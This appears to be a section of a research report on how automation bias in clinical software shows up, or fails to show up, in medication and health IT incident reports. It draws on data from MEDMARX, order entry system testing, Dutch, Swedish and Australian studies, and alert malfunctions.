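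Mardon and colleagues come closest to naming automation bias when they describe communication failures in which staff relied solely on electronic transmission to pass on information. They call this a significant finding but do not count the cases. If an order fails to arrive and the sender assumes it did because they heard nothing, that would be an omission error if there was some way to find out.

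Analysts linked very few of these reports to clinical decision support, the kind of software used in most experiments on automation bias. UHC's analysts linked it to 8 of the 1,559 events, and ECRI's linked it to 2 of the 171 and none of the 671. Reporters may have described a missing drug warning as a problem with the order entry system that should have displayed it. An analyst looking for reliance on software should therefore also read reports about order entry, medication records and documentation, where most of the possible cases are likely to be.

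## Order entry errors in medication error reporting programs

One of the largest collections of order entry reports comes from MEDMARX, a voluntary US program for reporting medication errors. National voluntary programs do not punish reporters and mostly accept anonymous reports, according to Pharmacy Times' *From Blame to Data* (2026). These programs receive many reports of errors that harmed nobody, including those a pharmacist or nurse caught in time.

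### How MEDMARX recorded causes and harm

The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for medicines, launched MEDMARX in the late 1990s. Subscribing hospitals submitted reports anonymously over the internet. Nosek, McMeekin and Rake, in *Standardizing Medication Error Event Reporting in the U.S. Department of Defense*, list 13 required fields, including the stage of the medication process, the type of error, its cause and any contributing factors.

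MEDMARX graded outcomes from A to I using an index from NCC MERP, a US council on medication error reporting. The counts below come from *Data entry is a top cause of medication errors* (2005), a news article on USP's annual analysis, and cover the 235,159 reports that 570 facilities submitted in 2003.

| Category | Outcome | Reports in 2003 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No error yet, but circumstances that could cause one | 37,023 | 15.7% |
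| B | Error did not reach the patient | 90,296 | 38.4% |
| C | Error reached the patient without harm | 90,012 | 38.3% |
| D | Patient needed monitoring or intervention to confirm there was no harm | 14,271 | 6.1% |
| E–H | Harm, from temporary to life-threatening | 3,533 | 1.5% |
| I | Error may have contributed to the patient's death | 24 | 0.01% |

Two of the cause codes concern typing into a computer. According to USP's *Computer Entry a Leading Cause of Medication Errors*, "computer entry" means that someone entered wrong or incomplete information at any stage. The order entry code, which USP added in May 2003, applies only if that person was a licensed prescriber. In the Dilantin case, the pharmacy staff member's error would be coded as computer entry, but neither code would cover the nurse's action in following the screen. In 2003 computer entry was the fourth most common cause, with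 27,711 reports, while order entry had 7,029.

None of the 18 leading causes was reliance on a computer. The Dilantin nurse's error would probably count as a "performance deficit", a mistake by someone who had the necessary skill and knowledge. That was the largest cause, with 81,204 reports, so it doesn't help much in finding automation bias. "System safeguards inadequate or lacking" (6,867 reports) is a better place to look for omission errors.

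### The 2003 order entry errors

Zhan, Hicks and colleagues (2006), in *Potential benefits and problems with computerized prescriber order entry*, studied the order entry errors that MEDMARX facilities reported over seven months of 2003. Of more than 7,000 errors, about 0.1%, or roughly seven, caused harm, compared with 1.5% of all MEDMARX reports that year.

The low figure may be due more to later checks than to the software. A pharmacist and a nurse usually see an order before the patient receives the drug, so they have two chances to catch a mistake. Errors involving automated dispensing cabinets, which are used later in the process, harmed patients in 1.3% of cases. Many order entry reports therefore probably describe cases in which someone did check the computer.

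*CPOE study shows drop in hospital errors* (2006), a newsletter article, gives more of the study's results. Dosing errors made up 51.4% of the order entry errors, and the next category, "unauthorized drug", made up 3.6%. Reporters could name several causes, and the most common were lack of knowledge (57.9%) and computer entry (43.4%). Distraction was a contributing factor in 78.3%.

The distraction figure may not be a percentage of all the reports. For the larger group of computer entry errors, USP lists distraction as a contributing factor in 56.5%, or 3,293 reports. Those numbers imply a total of about 5,830, a fifth of the 27,711 computer entry reports, so USP apparently left out reports with no contributing factor. Distraction was listed in 12% of all computer entry reports.

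### Why the comparison of facilities fails

Zhan and colleagues also compared facilities with and without order entry. Those with order entry reported fewer inpatient errors and more outpatient errors, but the researchers could not determine whether the differences were statistically significant. Facilities with order entry were also less likely to report errors that reached or harmed patients (p < 0.01 for each). AHRQ's *Computerized prescribing may reduce some harmful medication errors* seems to conflate these findings, because it describes more outpatient errors "that reached or harmed patients" at facilities with order entry.

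The comparison cannot show whether order entry raises or lowers risk, because facilities differ so much in how readily they report. Nosek and colleagues found that some US military facilities routinely reported five or fewer medication events a month while others consistently reported more than 100, and that reporting varied even between facilities of similar type and size. Differences this large could hide almost any effect of the software, and the low p-values don't rule this out because they account only for chance.

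The share of reports that involve harm has the same weakness. Suppose two hospitals each report 10 harmful errors, but one also reports 490 harmless errors and the other 1,990. The share is 2% at the first hospital and 0.5% at the second, although the same number of patients came to harm. Order entry could lower the percentage just by making harmless errors easier to notice.

Zhan recommended studying a hospital before and after it installs order entry. This removes the differences between hospitals, but comparing voluntary reports would still be misleading if the new software changed what staff noticed or reported. Researchers would need to find errors another way, such as by reviewing charts.

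### What 10,060 narratives contained

Zhan and colleagues also analyzed the text of the order entry reports, but only for seven months of 2003. *Computerised physician order entry-related medication errors* (Schiff, Amato and colleagues, 2015) covered January 2003 to April 2010, when the program received 1.04 million reports. Reporters had marked order entry as a contributing cause in 63,040 of them (6.1%). The researchers reviewed all 191 of these that involved harm and a random sample of the rest, 10,060 in total.

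One of three clinical pharmacists coded each report for what happened, why it happened and what might have prevented it. They developed the codes as they read, refined them at weekly meetings and took difficult cases to the whole team. For the first two questions they could use only the report itself, and they chose "unknown" if it had too little detail. For prevention they could also draw on their own expertise. They ended up with 101 codes for what happened, 67 for why and 73 for prevention. The five most common of each were:

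| What happened | Why it happened | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect directions (2,088) | Unknown (5,326) | Unknown (3,021) |
| Wrong dose or strength (877) | Two or more electronic systems (1,211) | Integration of systems (1,520) |
| Missing or wrong quantity (877) | Abbreviations (494) | Standard dosing regimens (1,142) |
| Unknown (680) | Procedures not followed (480) | Education or training (791) |
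| Wrong schedule (566) | Profiling not done or done wrongly (443) | Standard wording for directions (775) |

Reporters had marked order entry as a cause in every case, but the pharmacists could determine its role in only 5,004 reports, about half. In a check of about 100 reports, the pharmacists agreed moderately on what happened (kappa 0.56) and why (kappa 0.58).

Reliance on the software is not among the 25 most common reasons. "Alert ignored or overridden" is, with 153 reports, but it usually describes the opposite problem. The prevention codes are more useful for studying automation bias. The pharmacists thought that better checks for duplicate orders might have prevented 403 errors, and dose range checks 212. Those reports are good candidates for omission errors because the software could have given a warning and apparently did not, but the codes do not record whether anyone expected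 one.

### Entering the errors into working systems

Schiff and colleagues then tested whether current order entry systems would stop the kinds of errors described in the reports. They picked 338 reports as possible test cases and combined them into 21 scenarios, chosen for frequency, severity, how widely they applied and how easily they could be tested. Eighteen were erroneous orders, such as overdoses, wrong units and drugs to which the patient was allergic. The other three were correct but complicated orders, such as a steroid dose that falls in steps.

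The tests covered 13 systems, including the leading commercial products, at 16 sites. At each site, one or two clinicians with at least a year's experience with the system entered the orders for test patients. They knew the orders were problematic, but the researchers asked them to work as they normally would, including any usual workarounds. Observers rated how hard each order was to enter.

| Result | Orders | Share of the 357 testable orders |
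|---|---|---|
| Easy: accepted with no warning or extra steps | 100 | 28.0% |
| Minor workarounds: no warning, but a step such as changing a default dose | 101 | 28.3% |
| Some protections: a warning that the user could ignore or dismiss with a click | 69 | 19.3% |
| Difficult: accepted only after a deliberate effort | 28 | 7.8% |
| Impossible | 59 | 16.5% |

In total, 298 erroneous orders went through. The published figure of 79.5% is based on all 375 orders, including 18 that could not be tested. Without those 18, the share is 83.5%.

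The number of orders accepted without a relevant warning is less certain, but it is between 201 and 260 (56% to 73%). According to the ease ratings, 201 orders (56.3%) went through with no warning. A separate count found no warning for 216 orders and only irrelevant warnings for another 44, which makes 260 in total. If all 59 blocked orders were among these 260, then 201 were accepted without a relevant warning; if none were, all 260 were.

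Systems accepted some extremely dangerous orders. In 75% of attempts, they accepted an order for 60 mL of insulin instead of 60 units. At the usual strength of 100 units per mL, 60 mL contains 6,000 units. In 37.5% of attempts, no specific warning appeared for a thousandfold overdose of the thyroid drug levothyroxine. Systems accepted orders for pioglitazone, a diabetes drug that can worsen heart failure, for patients with heart failure in 87.5% of attempts. Each scenario had only about 21 attempts on average, so these percentages are rough.

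One system gave no alerts for the erroneous orders. Staff had turned off all alerts for an upgrade several months earlier, and nobody noticed they were still off until the researchers ran their tests.

*The vulnerabilities of computerized physician order entry systems* (2015) describes the design problems behind the results. Whether an alert appeared depended partly on how the user entered the order. Some screens mixed relevant warnings with unrelated ones, and some warnings about dangerous drug interactions appeared only after the user had placed the order. A doctor who has seen a system catch an interaction could reasonably expect it to do so every time, unaware that entering the same order another way bypasses the check.

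### What the tests reveal about reliance

An incident report about a missing warning usually depends on someone noticing the error, often after the patient has received the drug. Test orders can reveal missing warnings before any patient is involved, and so show where a clinician who relied on a warning would be unprotected. Because researchers know how many test orders they entered, they can also calculate how often warnings fail to appear, which incident reports alone don't allow.

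They do not show that any clinician did count on one. The testers knew the orders were wrong and had agreed to enter them, so their acceptance of a silent screen is not automation bias. The chance that a dangerous order reaches a patient is roughly

P(reaches patient) = P(prescriber enters it) × P(system lets it through) × P(nobody else catches it)

The tests measured only the middle term. The first and last terms rise if people check less because they expect the software to warn them. Estimating that effect requires an experiment with a control group that has no alerts, like the one by Lyell and colleagues. Schiff and colleagues did not study how often pharmacists or nurses would have intercepted the orders.

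The researchers chose scenarios that had already caused trouble and used a convenience sample of systems, so the 83.5% is not a failure rate for everyday prescribing. A system should not necessarily warn about every order it let through, because more warnings could increase alert fatigue. The study was not designed to find the best balance between catching errors and limiting warnings.

A hospital can use the same method on an individual report to help settle the first step of the reading test. If a nurse writes that no alert appeared for a duplicate drug, someone can enter the same order for a test patient and see whether the system warns about it. The test needs to use the same settings and way of entering the order as in the incident, because both affect the alerts. Results from one hospital may not apply to another, even with the same product. Schiff and colleagues cite earlier tests,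 run with a tool from the hospital safety organization the Leapfrog Group, in which detection of dangerous orders varied widely between hospitals that had bought the same vendor's system.

Later work suggests that order entry software more often fails to stop an error than helps to cause one. For *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* (2017), two pharmacists independently reviewed 2,522 medication error reports from six sites and judged that 1,308 were related to order entry. The software had actively contributed to the error in 171 of these (13.1%). In the other 1,137 (86.9%), it had not caused the error, but an optimal system might have prevented it. These 1,137 reports may include omission errors, but they can't all be counted as such, because an optimal system might catch many errors that no prescriber expects the real one to catch. The pharmacists could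 assign a cause in only 403 of the 1,308 reports.

### The Dutch medication incidents

In *Classification of medication incidents associated with information technology*, Cheung, van der Veen and colleagues (2014) applied the Magrabi classification to reports from Dutch hospitals and community pharmacies. They analyzed 4,161 incidents that the national medication incident program received from March 2010 to February 2011 and classified 668 (16.1%) as related to IT.

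| | Community pharmacies | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 1,643 | 2,518 |
| Related to IT | 351 (21.5%) | 317 (12.6%) |
| Leading problem | Choosing the wrong medicine (150, or 41.0%) | Input during order entry (187, or 55.3%) |

The percentages in the last row imply totals of about 366 and 338, slightly more than the number of IT incidents, so they are probably percentages of problems rather than incidents.

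The Dutch share of 16.1% and the 6.1% of MEDMARX reports marked as order entry measure different things. According to ECRI's *IT-Related Medication Incidents* (2014), Cheung and colleagues included pharmacy software and other systems, and they found the incidents with search terms. The MEDMARX figure covers only order entry and depends on reporters marking it. USP's estimate that nearly 20% of its 2003 reports involved computers or automation is a closer match for the Dutch share.

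Most of the pharmacies' wrong choices involved poorly designed screens and confusion between drug names, much like the pharmacy error in the Dilantin case. Picking the wrong line is usually a slip, so automation bias is more likely in whoever handled the prescription next. If a colleague compared the box only with the printed label, the two would match even though both were wrong.

### Finding later reports

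USP transferred MEDMARX to the software company Quantros in 2008. RLDatix, another safety software company, bought Quantros's patient safety business in 2019. NCC MERP revised its harm index in October 2022, so analysts comparing harm before and after that date should check which version each report used.

Newer reports may still lack the information needed to connect them with test results. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review, notes that most countries' reporting systems have no core field for the record system involved or the steps the user took in it. Without those details, an analyst who reads that "no alert fired" can't tell which product to test or how to enter the order in the test.

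## How reports divide blame between user and system

Studies of health IT incidents disagree widely on whether the software or the user is usually at fault. The table compares six collections of incident reports that researchers coded with versions of the Magrabi classification.

| Collection | Counted | Technical | Use | Source of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health IT in MAUDE | 712 problems | 96% | 4% | Mostly manufacturers, under device rules |
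| Machine learning devices in MAUDE | 266 events | 93% | 7% | Mostly manufacturers, under device rules |
| England's national programme | 1,606 problems | 92% | 8% | Events managed by an IT safety team |
| Wales | 149 incidents | 77% | 10% | Staff reports filed under IT failure |
| Australian state database | 117 problems | 55% | 45% | Voluntary staff reports of any incident |
| Pennsylvania, 2012 | 3,921 codes | 24% | 75% | Hospital reports of any safety event |

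Warm and Edwards could not classify the other 13% of the Welsh incidents. The Pennsylvania shares come from adding up the published counts for each code. Human data entry accounts for most of the 75%.

Sampling error explains little of the variation in these percentages. *An analysis of computer-related patient safety incidents* covered 117 problems, so its 55% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, still far from both 96% and 24%. The unit of counting matters more. The Welsh and machine learning studies gave each incident a single category, so an event with both a software fault and a failure to check was counted under only one of them. The Pennsylvania analysts could assign several codes to a report, but gave 76% of reports just one.

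### Why the databases disagree

Manufacturers must report dangerous malfunctions but usually not harmless mistakes by users, which keeps the share of technical problems in MAUDE high. The law also affects which software appears in the database. Sparnon and Marella note that radiology and image storage systems were regulated devices when they wrote, while health record, order entry and pharmacy systems were not. In *Building Usability Knowledge for Health Information Technology*, a later analysis of some of the same MAUDE reports, 107 of 229 incidents involved imaging software and 79 involved order entry, health record, medication administration or pharmacy software. Staff type most drug orders into these last four kinds of system, so mistyped doses are less likely to appear in MAUDE.

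The people who write the reports also notice different problems. According to Sparnon and Marella, engineers employed by manufacturers and hospitals typically write the MAUDE reports, while risk managers collect Pennsylvania's reports from clinical staff, who seldom know enough to suspect a faulty interface. The usability analysis mentions a similar contrast within MAUDE, where manufacturers explained how the software failed and health professionals emphasized training and poor fit with clinical work.

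Filing practices affect the share of incidents attributed to technical problems. The Welsh search covered only one IT failure category, which raised its technical share. Pennsylvania's share is lower because its analysts can't see outages filed as infrastructure failures.

The 72-point gap between MAUDE and Pennsylvania cannot be divided exactly among these causes, but two comparisons give rough estimates. ECRI's request for health IT events from US hospitals produced a technical share of 56%, 32 points above Pennsylvania's 24%, even though the same device law applied to both. Coding rules probably matter less. If Sparnon and Marella had counted the 221 reports of overwritten defaults as use problems, Pennsylvania's technical share would have fallen only to 18%.

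### Two accounts of the same event

A better test is to compare what two parties wrote about the same incident. In Sweden, manufacturers must investigate incidents that staff report with medical devices and health IT systems. *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden* coded 37 incidents twice, once from the reporter's description and once from the manufacturer's findings. The published data give a cause from both sources for 32 of the incidents.

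| Cause in the reporter's account | Manufacturer: technical | Manufacturer: human | Manufacturer: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical (25) | 17 | 8 | 0 |
| Human (7) | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Manufacturers and reporters gave different causes for 15 of the 32 incidents, or 47%. The article mistakenly says "over two-thirds". The number of purely technical causes only fell from 25 to 23, so the disagreement isn't visible in the totals. The two groups agreed on 53% of the incidents, less than the 62% expected by chance from these totals.

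After investigating, manufacturers changed the cause from technical to human in eight incidents and from human to technical in six, so they did not simply shift blame to users. In three of the eight, the problem was the system's configuration, so whoever set up the software may have been responsible. The sample is small and includes only incidents that manufacturers had investigated. Still, an analyst should treat the cause given in an uninvestigated report as provisional.

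### How manufacturers describe fault

In some MAUDE reports, manufacturers reply that the device was not at fault. In one report on a machine learning device, the manufacturer wrote that the device had probably not malfunctioned and that "the incident was a result of user error". In another, the manufacturer attributed inaccurate scans to "training or improper scanning of the patient". In a third, the manufacturer wrote that the system and software had "functioned as designed", but this does not rule out poor design.

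In two reports, a maker of radiotherapy planning software also wrote that the device had worked as designed, but added that "usability improvements will be considered to prevent similar use errors". The company did not commit to making any. Other manufacturers may have improved their products without mentioning it in MAUDE.

Of these events, 93% count as technical. Most of those are mechanical failures such as broken parts, which manufacturers must report and which leave little room to blame anyone. Disputes over fault, including manufacturers' claims that users were to blame, mainly concern the few events in which someone used a device that was apparently working. The coders largely followed the cause given in the report for those events, so a manufacturer's opinion could determine how an event was counted.

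Contracts can also reduce a supplier's reasons to accept fault. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors center at the hospital group MedStar Health, says that contracts for electronic health records typically include a hold-harmless clause. This clause leaves liability with the health care provider instead of the supplier. Ratwani sees the same pattern emerging for AI, as states pass rules that put the burden on providers, and would prefer that everyone who contributes to a safety problem be accountable. This is one expert's account, not a survey of contracts. If Ratwani is right, a hospital that codes an event as technical may be passing it to a supplier with little financial reason to fix the fault.

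### How staff describe fault

Front-line staff may report only that they selected the wrong drug, without mentioning the software. Sparnon and Marella's keyword search could not find such reports, so their published examples don't include any.

Even when a report mentions the software, its wording can suggest who was at fault. In the magnesium oxide case, the reporter wrote that the physician had not entered a stop date "as per proper procedure". The pharmacist and nurses then overlooked the physician's typed note, but the reporter wrote only that the instructions were "not acknowledged". This wording makes the physician appear to have broken a rule, but it doesn't identify who made the later decisions, which are the ones that may involve automation bias.

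Cooper, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Nature of Blame in Patient Safety Incident Reports*, measured how often reports blame someone. They randomly sampled primary care reports made to the NRLS in England and Wales between 2005 and 2013, and had 2,148 after exclusions, mostly from general practice and community nursing. They counted a report as blaming someone if its narrative included a judgment that one or more people had fallen short or been at fault. A description of a system failure did not count.

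By this definition, 975 reports (45%) blamed a person. Reporters blamed someone else in 894 reports (42%) and themselves in only 28 (1%). A second coder checked 10% of the sample, and agreement was good (kappa 0.81). The sample favored severe and recent incidents, so 45% is not an exact rate for the whole database. Some of the blame may have been deserved.

These results cast doubt on the idea that the staff who filed Pennsylvania's many wrong-input reports were describing their own mistakes. If hospital staff report errors the way primary care staff do, most of those reports describe a colleague's mistake, and the writer may not know what the colleague's screen displayed. Reports that assign blame may also omit useful detail. Cheney's *Avoid Punitive Approach to Your Safety Event Reporting* describes a study in *Annals of Emergency Medicine* that found nonpunitive wording was better at identifying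 what contributed to an event.

Reporters blamed another person less often when they gave faulty or missing equipment as the main contributing factor (8 of 35 reports, 23%) than when they gave staff factors (203 of 351, 58%). In one report that blamed no other person, a computer printed the dose of amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug, as half a tablet daily, although the prescription and the patient's computer record both had the correct dose of one and a half. The reporter blamed only the computer and did not mention whether anyone had compared the printout with the prescription or the record.

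### Usability flaws behind the errors

Coding each problem as either technical or use can hide the role of human factors. The usability analysis reexamined 359 of the 678 MAUDE reports behind the 96% to 4% split, chosen because the earlier study had identified human factors issues in them. More than half of the reports therefore involved human factors, although only 4% of the problems were classified as use problems. This is probably because the Magrabi classification treats a confusing display as a technical problem, even though it causes harm by misleading a person.

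Human factors experts searched 359 reports for usability flaws, meaning features of a system that make a user's task unpleasant, inefficient or impossible. They accepted only reports that described a flaw factually, with no need to guess, and 249 (69%) qualified. This percentage understates how informative the reports were, because 117 were follow-ups to earlier reports, and the experts left out those that added nothing relevant. The reports described a flaw in 229 of the 242 incidents (95%).

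Far fewer reports explained what the flaw led to. The experts could trace a flaw to a problem for the user and then to an outcome in 46 incidents, and in 36 of these the outcome was a clear patient safety issue. Of those 36, 31 involved software for orders, records or medication. In 26 of the 31, clinicians' information was wrong, ambiguous, missing or hard to find.

The main problems for users included distrust of the system, errors, missed information and extra work. Excessive trust was not among them, though some of the errors may have involved it. In two incidents, the software let clinicians order duplicate or additional drugs without a warning, and the patients received them. To tell whether excessive trust was involved, a coder would need to know whether the clinicians had relied on the software to warn them.

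### Does "automation bias" blame the user?

One objection to looking for automation bias in these reports is that using the term blames the user's judgment, even though a commission error occurs only when the system's output is wrong. Product labeling makes it easier to blame the user, because some devices carry a statement that the clinician "retains the ultimate responsibility for making the pertinent diagnosis", and a manufacturer can then treat any failure to catch a wrong result as the clinician's fault.

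Attributing an incident to automation bias also encourages more training, which may not help much. The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment missed more errors when alerts were faulty, even though the researchers had told them to check everything. In the talk that Healthcare Innovation covered, Ratwani described simulations in which 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient. Ratwani concluded that people are generally poor at this kind of vigilance, not that the physicians were careless.

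The opposite objection is that coding an incident as purely technical hides a failure to check. If a hospital repairs the interface in the enoxaparin case, the start dates will be right, but nurses may go on signing orders without comparing them with anything, and a different fault could get through. Hospitals count on pharmacists and nurses to catch errors, so they need to know when those checks aren't working.

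Both objections have merit, because a wrong output usually has to get past a person to affect a patient:

P(error reaches patient) = P(wrong output) × P(accepted | wrong output)

Suppose an interface changes the date on 50 of every 100,000 orders, and nurses accept 45 of the 50. A repair that prevents 90% of the changes would leave about 5 errors reaching patients, while better checking that catches half of the wrong dates would leave 25. The repair prevents more errors here and doesn't depend on constant vigilance, so it should usually come first. But the 90% acceptance rate suggests that nurses may also miss errors caused by the next fault. Dividing the blame for the 45 errors into percentages makes little sense, because either a fault-free interface or perfect checking would have prevented all of them.

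### Recording both

An analyst can avoid choosing between blaming the user and blaming the system by recording the system's condition and the person's decision in separate fields, and writing "not described" where the report omits either. Another field should record whom or what the writer blames, and whether the writer is a manufacturer, a colleague or the person involved.

The table shows how this applies to four events. In the radiotherapy case, from MAUDE, a user working from home on a small laptop accidentally clicked a function that moved the treatment target. The plan later passed review, and the patient received the first treatment in the wrong place.

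| Event | System's condition | Decision to examine | Where the report puts the fault | Grade for reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enoxaparin | Interface changed the start date | Nurse signed the order | Interface and nurse | Consistent with |
| Magnesium oxide | Order had no stop date; the limit was in a free-text box | Pharmacist verified the order and nurses gave extra doses | Mainly the physician | Consistent with |
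| Amiodarone | Computer printed the wrong dose | Not described | Computer | Cannot tell |
| Radiotherapy target | A stray click could move the target | Reviewer approved the plan | User, and the review that missed the error | Cannot tell |

Published results could give separate counts for events with only a system fault, only a failure by a person, both, or too little detail to decide. Separating the two also matters when software codes the reports. Jabin warns in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* that language models may reproduce the limits of classification on a larger scale. A model asked for one main cause will usually supply one, so it should be instructed to record the system's condition and the person's decision separately.

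## What goes unreported, and why omissions leave the least trace

The narratives and counts discussed so far all come from reported events. To find out how many errors go unreported, researchers have to look for errors themselves and then check whether staff had reported them.

### Errors found, noticed and reported

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015), in *What are incident reports telling us?*, audited 3,291 patient records for prescribing errors at two large teaching hospitals in Sydney, looked for evidence that staff had noticed the errors, and compared the results with the hospitals' incident reports. Observers also watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, made the same comparison at two Australian children's hospitals, using 7,785 records and 5,137 observed doses from 2016 to 2020.

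| | Teaching hospitals | Children's hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing errors found by audit | 12,567 | 11,302 |
| Of these, reported | 1.2 per 1,000 | 3.2 per 1,000 |
| Prescribing errors with potential for harm | 539 | 2,224 |
| Of these, noticed by staff | 118 (21.9%) | 580 (26.1%) |
| Of these, reported | 7 (1.3%) | 25 (1.1%) |
| Administration errors seen by observers | 2,043 doses with an error | 2,883 errors |
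| Of these, reported | 0 | 0 |

Most of the potentially harmful errors went unreported because nobody noticed them. Staff at the teaching hospitals noticed about 22% and reported about 6% of those. At the children's hospitals, the figures were 26% and 4%. According to Macquarie University's summary of the first study, staff may have noticed some errors without noting them in the record. If so, staff noticed more errors and reported a smaller share of them, but the overall reporting rate would still be 1.3%.

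Actual harm made a report more likely, but not enough to make the reports reliable. At the children's hospitals, 40 prescribing errors harmed patients. Staff noticed seven of these and reported four. They reported none of the 144 administration errors that caused harm.

The absence of reports on administration errors is a problem for the study of automation bias. A pharmacist or nurse may question a prescription, but often nobody checks the work of the nurse who gives the dose. The nurse in the Dilantin case made an administration error, and it reached a national database only because staff found it the next morning.

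Westbrook and colleagues also found that the hospital with more incident reports had fewer errors at audit, so a regulator who took more reports to mean worse safety would have ranked the two hospitals in the wrong order.

American figures for harm of all kinds are less extreme. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed the care of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and found 299 harm events. It later asked the hospitals whether they had recorded them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the hospitals responded about 266 events. They had captured 94 of these (35%) and missed 49%, and the rest were unclear. They were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm.

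An earlier review, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that staff had not reported 86% of events. The newer figure of about half also covers other surveillance systems, so the fall from 86% does not show that staff now report more. Hospitals most often captured the 94 events through record review (54%) or real-time patient monitoring (40%).

### Evidence specific to health IT

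No published study appears to have followed a set of health IT events to see what share of them staff reported. Sittig, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Current challenges in health information technology–related patient safety*, state that the vast majority of safety concerns related to electronic records are never identified, let alone reported. They cite earlier work for this but give no percentage.

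Audits provide indirect evidence. Westbrook and Raban's *Need medicine in hospital?* (2024) describes their team's review of more than 35,000 medication orders at one hospital. Up to one in three medication errors were technology-related, meaning the software's design or functionality had made them easier to make. The rate was the same four years after installation as in the first year. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 hospital medication errors are IT-related*, these errors by then made up 43% of the total, so other kinds of error had probably become rarer.

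In the MEDMARX program, by contrast, reporters named order entry as a cause in only 6.1% of medication errors. The hospitals, years and definitions all differ, and published estimates of the technology-related share of medication errors range from 1.2% to 77.7%. But auditors also had more information than a reporter such as a ward nurse, who finds a wrong dose but doesn't see how the order was built. In *Understanding technology-related prescribing errors for system optimisation* (Raban, Merchant and colleagues, 2024), pharmacists examined how the prescriber had built each order, including any template or dose calculator, and then re-created the error in a test copy of the system.

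Even this audit would miss many omission errors. Raban and colleagues counted an error as technology-related only if it was unlikely or impossible on paper, and they excluded errors that the system failed to prevent because it lacked decision support. If a doctor prescribed an excessive dose, wrongly expecting the software to warn them, the error could fall outside that definition.

Asking directly on the reporting form does not bring in many reports either. In 2016, a large health organization in western Canada added the question "Was a computer system involved in this event?" to its form. *Characterization of Safety Events Involving Technology in Primary and Community Care* analyzed two years of answers from services in an urban area of about 630,000 people. Staff answered yes in 104 reports, or one a week. The researchers suspected that clinicians did not always recognize the role of technology,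 and that the word "computer" led some to overlook other devices.

Reporters rated only one of the 104 events as severe, and it involved missing information. A community clinic sent a patient to an emergency department because of critical laboratory results in the clinic's electronic record. The emergency staff never saw the results and released the patient without treatment. The reporter probably knew that the results existed, since the analysis covered reports from community services. The emergency staff may not have known that anything was missing.

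### The chain from event to count

An event enters an analyst's count only if someone notices it, links it to the system and files a report, and the analyst then codes it correctly:

coded reports = N × P(noticed) × P(linked | noticed) × P(filed | linked) × P(coded | filed)

Here N is the number of events, and each probability applies only to the events that passed the step before.

A commission error usually leaves a wrong drug or dose in the record, which a pharmacist, a nurse or the prescriber can compare with what the patient needed. In an omission error, the clinician misses a needed action because no alert appears, so nothing on the screen marks when they should have acted. If a doctor fails to order a blood test because no reminder appeared, the record of that visit looks the same as one for a patient who didn't need the test.

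When software fails to show a reminder for a test, someone may notice months later that the test is overdue. To link this to the software, they would have to know that a reminder should have appeared, and few clinicians know exactly which rules are active in their system. They are much more likely to conclude that the doctor forgot. Staff also miss the link to software in events they do report. Mardon and colleagues estimated that reporters wrongly answered "no" to the health IT question for about a quarter of true health IT events. The link is even harder to make when the reporter does not know that a product contains AI.

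*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) provides unusually good evidence on the first step. The team investigated four faults in the alerts of one Boston hospital's record system, two that stopped alerts from appearing and two that produced false ones. They estimated the number of missing or extra alerts by comparing the actual count with the number expected from normal periods.

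| Alert | Estimated effect | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | 9,774 missing | By chance, after more than three years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | 176,708 missing in 850 days | From researchers' graphs, after the alert had resumed |
| All reminders, after a software upgrade | 859,182 extra | Many users reported it immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | 69,592 extra in 19 days | Users began reporting it almost immediately |

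The amiodarone fault began in November 2009, when the system's internal code for this heart rhythm drug changed and nobody updated the alert. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so the alert failed only for new patients. The total number of alerts therefore fell gradually, as new patients replaced the old ones. A doctor who still saw the alert for some patients had every reason to think it worked for all of them. In February 2013, one of the researchers noticed while demonstrating the system that the alert did not appear for several test patients.

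The number of missing alerts does not equal the number of omission errors, because one alert can appear several times for the same patient and a doctor can order a test without a reminder. But if omission errors did result, apparently no report of them led anyone to the fault.

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) shows the same pattern in 68 faults at 14 US sites. In 33 cases an alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to appear. Users discovered 37 of the 68 faults and were much more likely to notice false alerts than missing ones, so the count of 18 probably understates how common missing alerts are.

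In one case, a hospital's connection to an outside service that advised on imaging orders failed for four days. The service normally produced more than 1,000 alerts a day, but none appeared during the failure and nobody complained. An automated monitor caught the fault. Some doctors may have noticed the missing alerts and been glad not to get them, but an incident database would look the same whether doctors didn't notice the fault or noticed it and didn't report it.

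Fear can stop a report at the third step. Westbrook and Raban describe a US nurse who searched a dispensing cabinet by typing two letters, selected the wrong drug and gave it to a patient, who had a cardiac arrest. The nurse faced a criminal trial. Colleagues who followed the case could easily have decided not to report their own errors. Fear probably deters reports of commission errors more than reports of omissions, because people who don't realize they have made an error aren't afraid to report it.

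### An illustration with 1,000 events of each kind

The percentages in this example are invented, because nobody has measured these steps separately for commission and omission errors. Suppose a group of hospitals has 1,000 of each in a year.

| Step | Commission errors | Omission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone notices | 400 (40%) | 100 (10%) |
| They link it to the system | 200 (50%) | 20 (20%) |
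| They file a report | 20 (10%) | 2 (10%) |

Omission and commission errors are equally common, but the database contains ten times as many reports of commission errors. Commission errors are four times as likely to be noticed and, once noticed, 2.5 times as likely to be linked to the health IT system.

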